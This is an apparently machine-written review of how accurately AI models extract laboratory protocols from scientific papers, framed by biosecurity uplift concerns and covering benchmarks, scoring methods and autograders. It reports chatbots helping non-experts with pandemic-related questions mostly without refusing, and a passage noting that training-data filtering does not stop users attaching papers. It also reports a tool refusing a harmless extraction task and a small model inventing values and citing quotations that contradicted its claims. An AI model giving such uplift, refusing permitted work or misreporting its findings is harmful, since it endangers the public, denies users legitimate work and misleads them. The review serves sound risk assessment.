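# Whether AI Systems Can Extract Hazardous Protocols from Published Papers Accurately Enough to Matter

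## What protocol extraction is and why it raises a dual-use question

Protocol extraction converts a procedure in a scientific document into a complete, ordered, structured record. A protocol is the ordered steps of an experiment, with the materials, amounts and conditions that each step needs. Each item in the record, such as a temperature, a duration or a solvent, is a field. Researchers extract protocols mostly for data. The materials literature alone contains about ten million publications, according to Kamatchi Sundaram, Prusty and Batra (2026), in *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction*, and only a small fraction of its contents is in searchable databases. With structured records, a laboratory can compare many routes to the same material, train software to predict properties, or feed instructions to automated equipment.

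Curators once did this work by hand. Around 2015, programs built on hand-written rules began to take over parts of it, and around 2023, large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, made it much easier to set up. *From Text to Insight* (Schilling-Wilhelmi, Ríos-García and colleagues, 2024) says that a team could now prototype in a two-day hackathon what would earlier have taken weeks or longer, and that LLMs might let non-experts extract structured data from chemistry papers. The paper presents this as a benefit, which it is for nearly all of the literature. But software that helps a non-expert extract a working procedure from a paper on battery materials might do the same with a paper whose procedure could cause serious harm.

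### Where a protocol sits in a paper

Papers seldom print a whole protocol in one place. The methods section usually gives the main steps and is the easiest part to work from. Chong and Colindres (2026) tested models on *LitXBench*, a benchmark built from 19 alloy papers, and found that they extracted processing conditions more reliably than measured properties. They suggest this is probably because a methods section describes the conditions in one continuous passage.

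*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for biology research tasks, describes the main text of most papers as a curated and incomplete account of the study. The detailed methods may be in supplementary files, which include PDFs, spreadsheets and other formats with no common layout. Tables list values for several samples side by side, and the meaning of a column can depend on a caption or on a symbol defined elsewhere in the paper.

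Figures can be even harder to extract. In *RxnExBench*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied two kinds of figure common in synthetic chemistry. One compares a reaction under varying conditions, and the other shows a range of starting materials under fixed conditions. In both, a drawing at the top gives the general reaction, the rows or small structures below it give the individual cases, and a footnote gives any remaining details. Understanding a row always requires the drawing and often the footnote too. To use such a figure, software needs a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text, and the model has to combine all three parts with some knowledge of chemistry. Chemistry-trained annotators took almost four hours on average to record one figure of the first kind in full, and more than five and a half for one of the second.

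Papers also leave out information. Kamatchi Sundaram and colleagues point out that authors often refer to a cited procedure for conditions or simply call them "standard". Synthesis procedures have no agreed file format with a slot for every value, as crystal structures do, which is one reason the same review ranks them among the harder kinds of materials data to extract.

### From pages to a record: the heat treatment of an alloy

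Suppose a paper describes two samples of one alloy. The researchers melted and cast both, then annealed them (held them at a high temperature to change the metal's internal structure). They annealed sample A at 1220 °C and sample B at 950 °C. The methods section names the furnace and the temperatures, a supplementary file lists the holding times, and a table gives the hardness of each sample. To produce the two protocols, a model must do four things.

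To extract a protocol, a model must find the relevant passages as well as read them. Laurent and colleagues tested these skills separately by asking questions about a figure to models given only the image, models given the whole paper, and models that had to find the paper first. Performance fell from each condition to the next.

An extraction system must read the papers, which includes turning a page image or PDF into clean text and numbers. A formula garbled at this stage carries through to every record that depends on it.

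Extraction must link each value to the right sample. In Chong and Colindres's formal definition of the task, a paper contains a set of materials *M*, each material *mᵢ* comes from a process *pᵢ* and has measurements *xᵢ*, and the extraction should return the full list of triples (*mᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*). This definition identifies a material by its process rather than its composition, which matters because samples A and B have the same composition, and software that files everything under the name of the alloy cannot keep them apart. Chong and Colindres saw this happen with LeMat-Synth, an extraction tool that organises its output by composition. From a real alloy paper, it produced a record with two annealing steps in a row for one material, at 1220 °C and then at 950 °C, although the paper reported these steps for different materials. *ProSearch* (2026), a benchmark for finding protocols that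 meet several conditions at once, guards against such mixtures by having an LLM write a separate record for every experimental configuration that a methods paragraph describes.

Finally, it must put the steps in order. Some ordering mistakes are easy to catch automatically. For example, *LitXBench* rejects any alloy record in which casting does not follow melting. It also rejects any composition that does not add up to 100%. The record with two annealing steps would pass both checks because nothing in it is metallurgically impossible.

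### Recall, invention and repair

A chatbot that produces a protocol may be recalling it from training rather than extracting it from a document. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) applied the analogy of open-book and closed-book exams to language models. In the open-book case, the model receives the source document, and in the closed-book case, it answers from what it learned in training. Extraction is open-book by definition, but an observer cannot always tell extraction from recall, because a model given a famous paper may still answer from memory. *ConSens* (2025) offers one way to check, by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to its answer with and without the document. If removing the document makes little difference, the answer probably did not depend much on it.

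The two sources of knowledge can also partly substitute for each other. *NanoKnow* (2026) compared a family of small models and found that the larger ones answered more questions from memory. Every model improved greatly when given a passage containing the answer, and the smaller ones gained most. The questions were general knowledge and the models were far less capable than current frontier models, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to results on laboratory procedures. Still, the pattern suggests that a weak model with the right paper can close some of the gap with a strong model without it.

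Writing a new protocol is a different task again, because the source does not contain the answer, but it often depends on extraction. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) describes training models to write biology protocols. The researchers first converted more than 12,000 existing protocols into uniform records, with fields for background, reagents and materials, equipment and procedure. They used hand-written rules for the tidy documents and an LLM for the rest, and the LLM also adjusted the order of steps where the original seemed inconsistent. Reordering steps is sensible when the aim is training data, but it edits the protocol as well as extracting it.

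*LabCompiler* (2026) defines protocol correction as a separate task, in which the system receives a defective protocol, with no list of possible answers, and must repair the defects without changing anything else. Laurent and colleagues have experts plant an error in a protocol, such as a changed incubation temperature, and then ask the model what would explain the failed result. If a paper misprints a temperature, faithful extraction reproduces the error that correction is supposed to fix.

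Researchers mostly test these abilities separately. *K-Bench* (2026) lists separate benchmarks for planning protocols, detecting errors in them and reasoning about them, and *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) adds the modification of real protocols. A high score on one ability is therefore weak evidence about another. In practice, however, a user who attaches a paper and asks for instructions may get a mixture of values from the paper, values the model recalled where the paper gives only "standard conditions", and values it made up. Risk assessments have to account for this mixture, because a model that fills a gap correctly gives the user more than the paper did, while a wrong value can ruin a procedure that the model otherwise copied perfectly.

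### The concern, and the classroom exercise of 2023

Dual-use knowledge serves legitimate research but could also be used to cause serious harm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the evidence, quotes the World Health Organization's description of work that is "intended for benefit, but might easily be misapplied to do harm". Some of this knowledge has long been in print, but most people have been unable to use it, partly because it takes training to find the relevant papers, understand them and fit them together. The worry is that LLMs might do this work for anyone who asks.

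An early statement of the worry came from Safeguarding the Future, a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, report that three groups of three or four participants without scientific training had one hour to find out whether a range of chatbots, including GPT-4, would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The groups reported that the chatbots had gathered published information from several specialist areas and explained it in accessible terms, mostly without refusing. Soice and colleagues concluded that LLMs would put dangerous capabilities within reach of people with little or no laboratory training.

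The exercise provides little evidence about extraction. The students did not have time to have a chatbot take them through a protocol, so nobody checked whether a model could turn a paper into correct instructions. The groups mainly saw chatbots find and explain literature, and nobody attempted any laboratory work. Soice and colleagues acknowledge that this was a qualitative classroom exercise without repeated prompts or detailed records, that the students had already heard experts discuss biological risks, and that the chatbots of the time could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process. The exercise did show that chatbots would engage with such requests, which was a legitimate reason to raise an alarm in 2023.

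Its biggest gap, as Peppin and colleagues observe, is the lack of a comparison group using only the internet. The students could even use search engines on their own devices during the hour, so the chatbots' contribution cannot be separated from that of an ordinary search. The relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much better people do with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. A mediocre answer may provide a good deal of uplift to someone who would otherwise have found nothing, while an excellent one provides none to someone who would have found the same answer in ten minutes.

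Later studies added the missing comparison. Two early ones, from the RAND Corporation with 45 participants and from OpenAI with 100, found no statistically significant uplift in planning or in access to information, but those results are old for this field. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found substantial uplift for novices on tasks done at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) took the comparison into a physical laboratory, but cautions that its results may not fairly estimate the worst case at the frontier. Neither 2026 study separately measures how accurately a model extracts a protocol from a paper, and hardly anyone has published a direct measurement of that in hazardous fields.

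### Four questions to ask in order

Whether extraction adds to the danger of a published procedure depends on four things, and it helps to take them in sequence.

1. Does the paper contain the procedure?
2. Does the system read it correctly?
3. Can the reader use the result?
4. Would a restriction change anything?

Chong and Colindres remark that papers often omit critical details and leave readers to infer them, so much so that experts disagree about the right value. If a step is missing from the paper, its supplement and the works it cites, an AI system cannot extract it, and anything the system supplies in its place is recall or guesswork.

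The second is about accuracy, which cannot be judged just by counting correct numbers. As the alloy example shows, a record can contain only values the authors reported and still describe an experiment that nobody performed.

A correct record may still be of little use. The annealing protocol is useless to someone without a furnace that reaches 1220 °C, and nearly useless to someone who cannot tell from the finished metal that the treatment has failed. Recognizing that failure takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and seldom write down. Peppin and colleagues make a similar point about biological risk, where access to information is an early stage and equipment, materials and trained people are needed later.

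The answer to the fourth question can be "no" even when the answers to the first three are "yes". Soice and colleagues proposed that developers remove the most dangerous publications from training data, and estimated that under 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, would account for nearly all of the risk. This limits what a model can answer from memory but does little about a user who attaches the paper to a prompt. Restricting access to the paper, in turn, doesn't affect what existing models have memorised or the copies already in circulation. Early sceptics took that reasoning further and argued that a chatbot could add nothing to what a search engine already offered. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, disagrees in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* He sees a stark difference between getting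 all the information in one synthesized answer and searching, probably without success, for the pieces. The size of that difference for a given paper depends on how scattered its protocol was and how much of it the model gets right.

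## Defining useful accuracy and scoring an extraction

Some researchers score extractions by single fields, some by whole records, and some by only the records that passed an earlier stage. The same output can score much higher by one method than by another, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows what was counted.

Most studies start from three measures. Precision is the share of returned items that are right, and recall is the share of true items that the model returned. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either of them is low. If the paper contains *t* items and the model returns *r*, of which *c* are correct, then

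precision = *c*/*r*, recall = *c*/*t*, and F1 = 2*c*/(*r* + *t*).

Suppose the alloy paper gives five fields for each of its two samples, and a model returns nine of the ten values.

| Field | Sample A, paper | Sample A, model | Sample B, paper | Sample B, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing temperature | 1220 °C | 1220 °C | 950 °C | 950 °C |
| Holding time | 20 h | 20 h | 50 h | 5 h |
| Furnace atmosphere | argon | argon | argon | (blank) |
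| Cooling | water | water | air | air |
| Hardness | 410 HV | 410 HV | 455 HV | 455 HV |

Eight of the nine returned values are right, so precision is 8/9, or 0.89. Recall is 8/10, or 0.80, and F1 is 16/19, or 0.84.

Exact record match is a harsher rule that counts a record as correct only if every required field is right. The paper has two records, the model returned two, and only sample A's is correct, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. The 0.84 score is a fair guide to how much work an editor would have correcting the output, while the 0.50 is a better guide to how often someone could use a record as it stands.

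### Pairing records before counting

Before counting anything, the scorer has to decide which returned record to compare with which true one. This is easy with two clearly labelled samples, but harder when a model returns twelve records for a paper that has ten, in a different order and under different names.

Chong and Colindres, like several others, use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching two lists. The scorer first rates how similar every returned record is to every true record. The algorithm then finds the set of pairs with the highest total similarity, using each record at most once. In the example, pairing A with A and B with B gives eight matching fields, while the crossed pairing gives only one (both samples mention argon), so the algorithm selects the first. Pairing the closest records first can leave the rest badly matched, so the algorithm maximizes the total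 instead. It does this without trying every combination, of which there are 3.6 million for ten records on each side. Unpaired returned records count as false, and unpaired true records count as missed.

Another way is to pair records by a key, a few fields that must agree. The choice of key changes what the score covers. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026), on drugs that make cells break down a chosen protein, gives results under two keys. One includes the assay type and the cell line, so a record with the wrong cell line is not matched, and the cell line is not scored separately. The other leaves both out of the key and scores them as ordinary fields. Under the first key, one set of potency values had an F1 of 0.998, but that score doesn't measure how often the model named the right cell line.

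A field-level score may also leave out unmatched records. *LitCurate* (2026), a system for building scientific databases, reached a field-level F1 of 97.6% on data about minerals in the Earth's lower mantle, but that figure covers only matched records. The system recovered 89.1% of the true records and 99.4% of the values within them, so roughly 89% of the true values reached the database. A competing model found slightly more of the records but made more mistakes within them, so which one is better depends on whether a missing record is worse than a wrong value.

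Field counts also ignore the order of the steps. *BioPlanner* (2023), an early benchmark for biology protocols, warned that scores based on overlapping words might miss a change in the order of actions. Chong and Colindres handle this by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the extracted sequence of steps into the true one.

An average score also depends on which fields it includes, and mixing easy fields with hard ones can make a system look ready for work that it does badly. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), the right answer to one yes-or-no field was "Yes" for all 536 papers, so a program that always printed "Yes" would have scored 100% on it. Noticing that a paper contains a given kind of data is also easier than recording the data. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with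 Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) reports that five frontier models had mean F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.80 for noticing the data, but only 0.61 to 0.67 for filling in the fields.

### How errors compound, and why the arithmetic can mislead

The more fields a protocol has, the more likely an extraction is to contain an error. If each field is correct with probability *p* and errors are independent, all *n* fields are correct with probability *pⁿ*.

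| Accuracy per field | Ten-field records free of error | Thirty-field records free of error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

A model would need about 99.65% accuracy on each field to get nine out of ten thirty-field records completely right, so a large share of protocols can contain errors even when the per-field score sounds close to perfect.

Complete extractions can be rare. *SciLitBench* (2026), a benchmark for literature reviews, tested Llama 3.3-70B, an older open-weight model, on 1,000 papers in stages. Of the 33 papers that reached the extraction stage, the model got every evaluated field right in four, or 12.1%. The sample is small, and a current frontier model would probably do better. But the strongest open-weight models in the same benchmark scored 0.97 on the year of publication, so a high score on one easy field did not indicate how many papers would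 be extracted completely.

The formula is only a rough guide, because errors cluster. If 100 records have ten fields each and 95% of the fields are right, there are 50 errors. If those errors fall independently, about 60 records are error-free. If they all fall in five records, 95 are error-free, and if no record has more than one, only 50 are. Real errors tend to have causes that affect several fields at once, such as a table the software garbled or a footnote the model missed, so the share of error-free records is often higher than the formula predicts.

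Clustering can also make errors harder to detect. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a test in which seven frontier models each extracted calcium-binding data from 18 articles five times. The researchers called an error random if the model made it in some runs and systematic if it made it in all five. Repeating the extraction can expose only random errors, and a user who sees the same wrong value five times may well trust it more. The models also had more trouble with fields that describe the context of a measurement than with the numbers themselves, so scoring only the numbers would have overstated the models' accuracy.

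Many fields don't matter to someone who wants to repeat the procedure. A field is critical if an error in it would make the procedure fail. A wrong value for the hardness of the finished alloy would not spoil the heat treatment, but holding sample B for 5 hours instead of 50 might. If only four of thirty fields are critical and every field is 95% accurate, all four are right in 81% of records, while all thirty are right in 21%. The 81% figure assumes that the critical fields are no harder to extract than the rest. If authors mention them only in passing, the average accuracy will overstate how often they are extracted correctly.

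Readers also catch some errors. If a reader corrects half of them, accuracy per field rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the share of thirty-field records without an error rises from 21% to 47%. An experienced metallurgist might find 5 hours suspiciously short, but a beginner would have no reason to doubt it.

### Accurate enough for whom?

How accurate an extraction must be therefore depends on who will use it and for what. Someone training software on thousands of alloy records can tolerate a few per cent of scattered errors, provided they aren't all in the same direction. Automated laboratory equipment might run the 5-hour treatment exactly as written. The metallurgist can use a record that omits the furnace atmosphere, because she can supply it from experience, but the beginner may be unable to continue without it.

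Whether an average is the right measure also depends on the purpose. A database builder needs good results across the whole literature and would reject a system that got only 12% of papers fully right. A person with a single procedure in mind needs one good record. For them, the same system offers a 12% chance of success, though they could not tell from the output whether the record was right. A risk assessment should therefore measure how often a given kind of user would end up with a record in which all the critical fields are right. Field-level F1 and exact record match don't measure this directly, because F1 gives credit for fields that don't matter and exact match rejects records over errors that don't matter.

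F1 also treats errors as interchangeable when they have quite different costs.

An omission is often the least serious error, because the user can see the blank, as in sample B, and go back to the paper. But an omitted step or sample may leave no blank. *SciLitBench* attributes most failures on its harder fields to incomplete recovery of the evidence, and the output still looked plausible.

An invented value looks like any other, so the user discovers it only by checking the source or by watching the procedure fail. F1 penalises a wrong value slightly more than a blank, because a wrong value lowers both precision and recall. If the model had left the holding time of sample B blank instead of writing 5 hours, its F1 would have risen only from 0.84 to 0.89, but the blank might have prevented a wasted furnace run in the laboratory.

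Misattributed values are harder still to catch because the values do appear in the source. If the model returns all ten values but swaps the two annealing temperatures, eight of ten fields are right and F1 is 0.80, close to the original score. Yet both records are wrong, so the exact-record score drops to zero. Pooling all the values without regard to the sample would produce a perfect score of 1.0.

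### Output that fits the format

Extraction software usually asks the model for output in a fixed format, which it can check automatically. Output that passes this check can still have the wrong contents, and a high reported "success rate" sometimes measures only whether the format was correct.

For example, Walther, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Scale-Up Plausibility of Metal-Organic Framework Syntheses*, built a dataset of 3,568 synthesis protocols to predict which might work at gram scale or above. Metal-organic frameworks are porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms. GPT-5.4 read the papers and filled in a schema, a list of fields with the type of value each may hold. If the output broke the schema, usually because a required field was missing or had the wrong type, the software returned the error message to the model for up to two more attempts. This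 happened for 8 to 10% of papers, and after the retries the extraction success rate exceeded 99%.

That rate counts completed extractions, whether or not their values are correct. A schema that expects a number of hours will accept 5 when the paper says 50. An error message about a missing required field might even lead the model to guess, although Walther and colleagues allowed many optional fields to stay blank where the paper gave no value. To check correctness separately, they compared the records from a random 10% of the papers with a human expert's annotations. Accuracy was 97.6% for the precursor (the starting material), solvent, time and temperature. If this is a rate per value and the errors are independent, about 91% of records would have all four right. That is a strong result for chemistry of this kind, but it covers only four parameters, and the schema also has fields for later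 steps such as washing.

Format failures can distort a comparison in the other direction. In *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests extraction from several types of document, six models made 210 attempts and produced valid JSON, a common format for structured data, in only 51% of them. In the valid outputs, 72.9% of the fields were correct. Counting invalid outputs as entirely wrong lowered the figure to 4.6%, largely because one document type with 369 fields supplied 84% of all field evaluations. *ExtractBench* warns against treating 72.9% as the accuracy the models would reach if someone repaired the formatting, because the documents that broke the format were also hard ones.

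How a study scores failures can change which method performs best. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) compares three ways of extracting data from 90 papers on intercropping, the practice of growing two crops in one field. Prompting the model directly was best for all six models when a missing output counted as an empty table, but for only four when the comparison was limited to papers where all three methods produced output.

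Evaluators should report the two rates separately. The second matters more for a risk assessment because a user can see when an output is broken and run the extraction again, but has no such sign when a well-formed answer is wrong.

### When experts dispute the answer key

All these scores depend on having correct answers to compare against, but annotators misread papers too, and papers leave room for interpretation. Chong and Colindres compared their own annotations with an earlier hand-made dataset covering 18 of the same papers, and only 87.4% of the measured values matched. They think their version is more accurate because they could spend longer on each paper. But LLM-assisted checks found dozens of errors that people had missed after several readings, and a few more turned up during the experiments, so they had to evaluate every model again.

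Errors in an answer key limit what a score can show. If 3% of the key is wrong, a perfect extraction scores 97%, and a model that scores 98% has probably reproduced some of the annotator's mistakes. Differences of a point or two near the top are then meaningless. If a paper is ambiguous and two experts would record different values, a scorer that accepts only one also marks a defensible answer as an error. Benchmarks that give the source of each value, as Chong and Colindres do, at least let readers check the key.

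### Using a model as the grader

A program can compare 950 °C with 950 °C, but it has more trouble deciding whether "overnight at room temperature" means the same as "16 hours at 22 °C", and even more trouble scoring a protocol written in prose. Experts can make these judgments, but they are slow and expensive. Many evaluators now use an LLM with a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain.

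The RAND Corporation's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, June 2025) reported on 11 LLMs that answered knowledge questions and wrote step-by-step instructions for common laboratory techniques. An automated grader scored the answers against rubrics, and preliminary investigations suggested that it matched human experts in applying them. Persaud and colleagues wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions. They also named two unsolved problems in writing the rubrics, the sequence of steps and clarity, both of which matter to anyone following a protocol. Because the models generated instructions rather than extracting them from a paper, the study provides evidence on whether automated grading works but almost none on the accuracy of extraction.

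A second RAND team, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), examined the agreement in more detail in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. They reused 48 questions from the earlier work, each with one answer from Mistral-7B, a small model. Three biologists with doctorates had scored every answer against a checklist of between 1 and 22 items. The team treated their average score as correct and measured other graders' errors as the distance from it, as a fraction of the scale. GPT-4.1 with the whole rubric in one prompt had a mean error of 0.120, slightly more than one item on a ten-item checklist. Three research assistants with at most introductory college biology had a mean error of 0.187. In the strictest test, which allowed for differences between individual graders, the model's advantage shrank to 0.015 and was no longer statistically significant.

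So the grader was about as good as a handful of non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. That is useful, but it falls far short of showing that the grader can replace a biologist. All the answers came from a single weak model, and a frontier model's fluent answer with one subtle mistake may be harder to grade. Dev and colleagues suspect that wrong labels and ambiguous questions in their test sets also limit how much further improvement they could detect. And a grader that misjudged a trivial item can have the same mean error as one that missed a critical step.

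The design of the rubric also matters, though the evidence is mixed. In the RAND tests, GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the whole checklist at once than with one item at a time, but splitting the list cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, from 0.263 to 0.155. *BenchBench-Protocol* used a newer model to grade each criterion separately and found no significant difference between two graders' scores. This suggests the grading is consistent, but two LLMs may overlook the same mistake. Partial credit seems to make automated grading less reliable. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), automated graders agreed with people at an F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 on yes-or-no criteria, and allowing a middle grade lowered agreement by about 20 percentage points.

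For *From Intention To Implementation* (2024), three experts reviewed an LLM's grading of 18 biomedical protocols. They judged the grading accurate 88.9% of the time for level of detail but only 71.3% for correctness, the lowest of the five dimensions. The experts agreed almost perfectly with each other about correctness, so vague criteria probably don't explain the low score. LLM graders have improved since then, but an evaluator can't assume they have improved at judging correctness, which matters most.

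Those experts also saw the LLM's scores and reasons before giving their verdict, which may have nudged them towards agreeing with it. *LabCompiler* avoids this. It sampled 30% of the answers from each model and type of task, and two of eight biologists independently scored each sampled answer without knowing which model wrote it or what score the automated grader had given.

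## How accurately models extract procedures from text

In early extraction software, a hand-written rule might record a number followed by "°C" near the word "annealed" as the annealing temperature. Chong and Colindres cite ChemDataExtractor and LeadMine, both from 2016, as examples, and say such programs often failed when information was scattered across a paper. One battery paper shortened the name of a five-element compound to "Na0.8", and software that missed the definition recorded an incomplete compound.

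Later programs learned to label words as materials, quantities or operations, but someone still had to work out which quantity belonged to which material. Language models could attempt both jobs at once. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review that covers models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old, puts the accuracy of a single model at about 80% on data from medical and social science studies. The models extracted simple items, such as a study's location, more accurately than complex ones, such as its outcomes.

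### Methods sections and scattered results

*LitXBench*, an alloy benchmark by Chong and Colindres, comes closest to directly measuring protocol extraction from research papers. Its 19 papers describe 101 materials and contain 1,426 measurements. Software converted each paper to text, keeping the tables and dropping the figures. A model then had to return every material with its processing steps, measurements and microstructure (the arrangement of crystals inside the metal). In the overall F1 score, measurements count for 50%, processing for 20%, and the list of materials and the microstructure for 15% each. The selected scores below are averages over three runs.

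| Method | Overall F1 | Measurements | Processing | Materials | Microstructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowMat2 (GPT-5.2) | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
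| Gemini CLI (3.1 Pro Preview) | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

The best overall F1 was 0.80, against 0.43 for KnowMat2, an earlier pipeline in which several models extract the data and check it over repeated rounds. The best score for processing, the part of the task closest to a protocol, was 0.88. Claude Code and Gemini CLI are coding tools built around the models named in brackets. The paper tests no models newer than those in the table.

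The scores in the processing column vary little. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, scored 0.84, four points below the best result and level with Gemini CLI, but its measurement score was 23 points below the best. It processed all 19 papers for $1.72, or about nine cents each. If the same holds elsewhere, a reader who wants only the procedure from a clearly written paper gains little from using the strongest model.

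Even with an F1 of 0.88, many extracted procedures could contain errors. If each step had an independent 88% chance of being right, a five-step heat treatment would be error-free about 53% of the time. That figure would be higher if errors clustered in the same procedures.

Results are harder to extract than processing steps because they are spread over tables, captions and discussion instead of a single methods section, and are often stated indirectly. One paper described the internal structure of one alloy in a series of four, then added that "the other two" showed it as well. To record this fact, a reader had to work out which three alloys were the main samples and which of them had just been discussed. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview missed it. Most of the low microstructure scores came from omissions, and overlooking indirect statements was a core weakness.

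Narrower requests produced better scores. When Chong and Colindres asked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for one mechanical property at a time, its F1 ranged from 0.88 to 0.95, compared with 0.71 for measurements in the full task. It found every tensile strength value, but 17% of the tensile strength values it returned were wrong or did not belong. The best models scored higher still on compositions, at 0.97.

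The exact figures may be unreliable. A single annotator extracted the data from all 19 papers, and later checks used Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which are also among the models tested. If one of these models misreads a paper in the same way as the answer key it helped check, its wrong answer is scored as correct. The papers are also open-access and were published between 2012 and 2020, so the models may have answered partly from memory.

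### Right values, wrong material

Many of the worst results in *LitXBench* came from software that organized its output by composition and so mixed up samples that differed only in their processing. The 101 materials have only 68 distinct compositions, so a system with one entry per composition cannot give 33 of them their own entries. Researchers often make the same alloy in several ways to see how processing affects it.

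Chong and Colindres measured the effect on processing steps with LeMat-Synth, the tool that gave one alloy two annealing steps from different samples. LeMat-Synth scored 0.58 with Claude Opus 4.6, 0.50 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.49 with GPT-5.2. The same models scored 0.86, 0.83 and 0.85 when they received the paper and a direct request for each material, so the way the software framed the task mattered far more than the choice of model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LeMat-Synth because Chong and Colindres wrote their own prompts for their own benchmark and had to translate LeMat-Synth's output into their categories, though they say they did so generously.

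Models have difficulty assigning values to materials even when they are given all the correct values. In another test, they received the paper along with the correct processing conditions and measurements in scrambled order, and only had to match them to materials. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.92, compared with 0.77 when it also had to find the values, so about a third of its shortfall from a perfect score remained. The smallest models scored 0.75 on the matching test.

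A record can also have the right number for the right sample but mislabel the measurement. KnowMat2, this time running on GPT-5, correctly extracted the yield strength of an alloy, the stress at which it begins to deform permanently. The value came from a compression test. At a later stage, another model had to convert the label to a standard term and chose tensile yield strength, which applies to a metal being stretched.

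### Specialised software and general models

An earlier chemistry benchmark complicates any conclusion from the alloy results that general models have overtaken specialised software. *Benchmarking Agentic Systems in Automated Scientific Information Extraction with ChemX* (Vepreva, Razlivina and colleagues, 2025) assembled ten datasets on nanomaterials and small molecules and ran extraction systems on two of them. One covers nanozymes, which are inorganic particles that speed up reactions as enzymes do, and the other covers complexes in which organic molecules bind a metal atom.

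GPT-5, the newest model in the study, had an F1 of 0.37 on nanozymes and 0.23 on the complexes. nanoMINER, designed for the nanozyme dataset, reached 0.80 there but could not be used on the complexes. The comparison therefore favored software built for the exact task, while KnowMat2 and LeMat-Synth had to use a format they were not designed for.

GPT-5's low scores are poor evidence of how well it can read a procedure. When Vepreva and colleagues converted the documents into structured text, with written descriptions of the images, its score on nanozymes rose from 0.37 to 0.58, so much of the initial loss seems to have come from how the file was handled. A version of GPT-5 set to reason for longer scored only 0.02 on nanozymes but 0.19 on the complexes, which looks more like a failed run than an inability to understand chemistry. Many of the molecules appeared only as drawings, which none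 of the systems could convert into the text codes that the answer key required. Vepreva and colleagues also report that the test used only two open-access articles, so one hard-to-read table could change a score substantially.

ChatGPT Agent, which had the best score on the complexes, did not complete the nanozyme task because it flagged possible violations of OpenAI's terms of use. The dataset concerns the catalytic properties of particles, so the safeguard blocked harmless work. Counting the refusal as an extraction failure would understate what the model could do.

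### Details wrongly flagged as missing

When a model cannot find a value in a paper, it may leave the field blank or record that the paper does not give the value. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (Sharma, 2026) tested how reliable these responses are. The model, qwen3:4b, has about four billion parameters and is small enough to run on a laptop. It searched papers on a family of two-dimensional materials for the settings of computer simulations, such as the software name and the size of the simulated cell. Like the steps of a protocol, these settings are conditions someone would need to repeat the work, though they describe simulations rather than laboratory procedures.

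An expert had labelled nine required settings in 25 papers, which gave 201 usable judgements. When the model recorded a setting as reported, it was right 95.7% of the time. It found only 67.3% of the settings that the papers did report. These rates imply the following counts:

| | Recorded by the model as reported | Recorded by the model as missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in the paper | 111 | 54 |
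| Absent from the paper | 5 | 31 |

Of the 85 settings the model recorded as missing, 54 were in the paper. Results improved with a larger graphics card that could hold the whole model in memory, but even in the best configuration, only 47.0% of the settings recorded as missing were actually missing. The model failed to find the name of the simulation software in roughly one paper in seven, although every labelled paper included it.

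A weak model asked what a paper leaves out will wrongly call many papers incomplete because it misses details that are there. If the paper contains a working procedure, this mistake makes it look safer than it is. Stronger models should miss less, though Sharma tests only one model. The best recall in *LitXBench* was 0.81, so omissions were still common among much more capable systems in early 2026.

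Precision was high partly because Sharma's software required the model to quote a supporting sentence and rejected the claim if it could not find a match in the paper. Precision here also refers only to whether the paper reports a setting at all, so a wrong value could still count as a success. The model gave the right software name for eight of ten papers in which the expert had recorded one.

Some of the wrong values came from the model's memory. It sometimes inserted the well-known cell size of penta-graphene, a proposed form of carbon, into papers about other materials. It also produced smooth series of plausible energies that the papers did not contain. A check for numbers that appeared nowhere in the document removed 51 values, or 16.4% of those it could test. In 30 cases the model marked a setting as reported but gave as evidence a quotation stating that the authors had not reported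 it.

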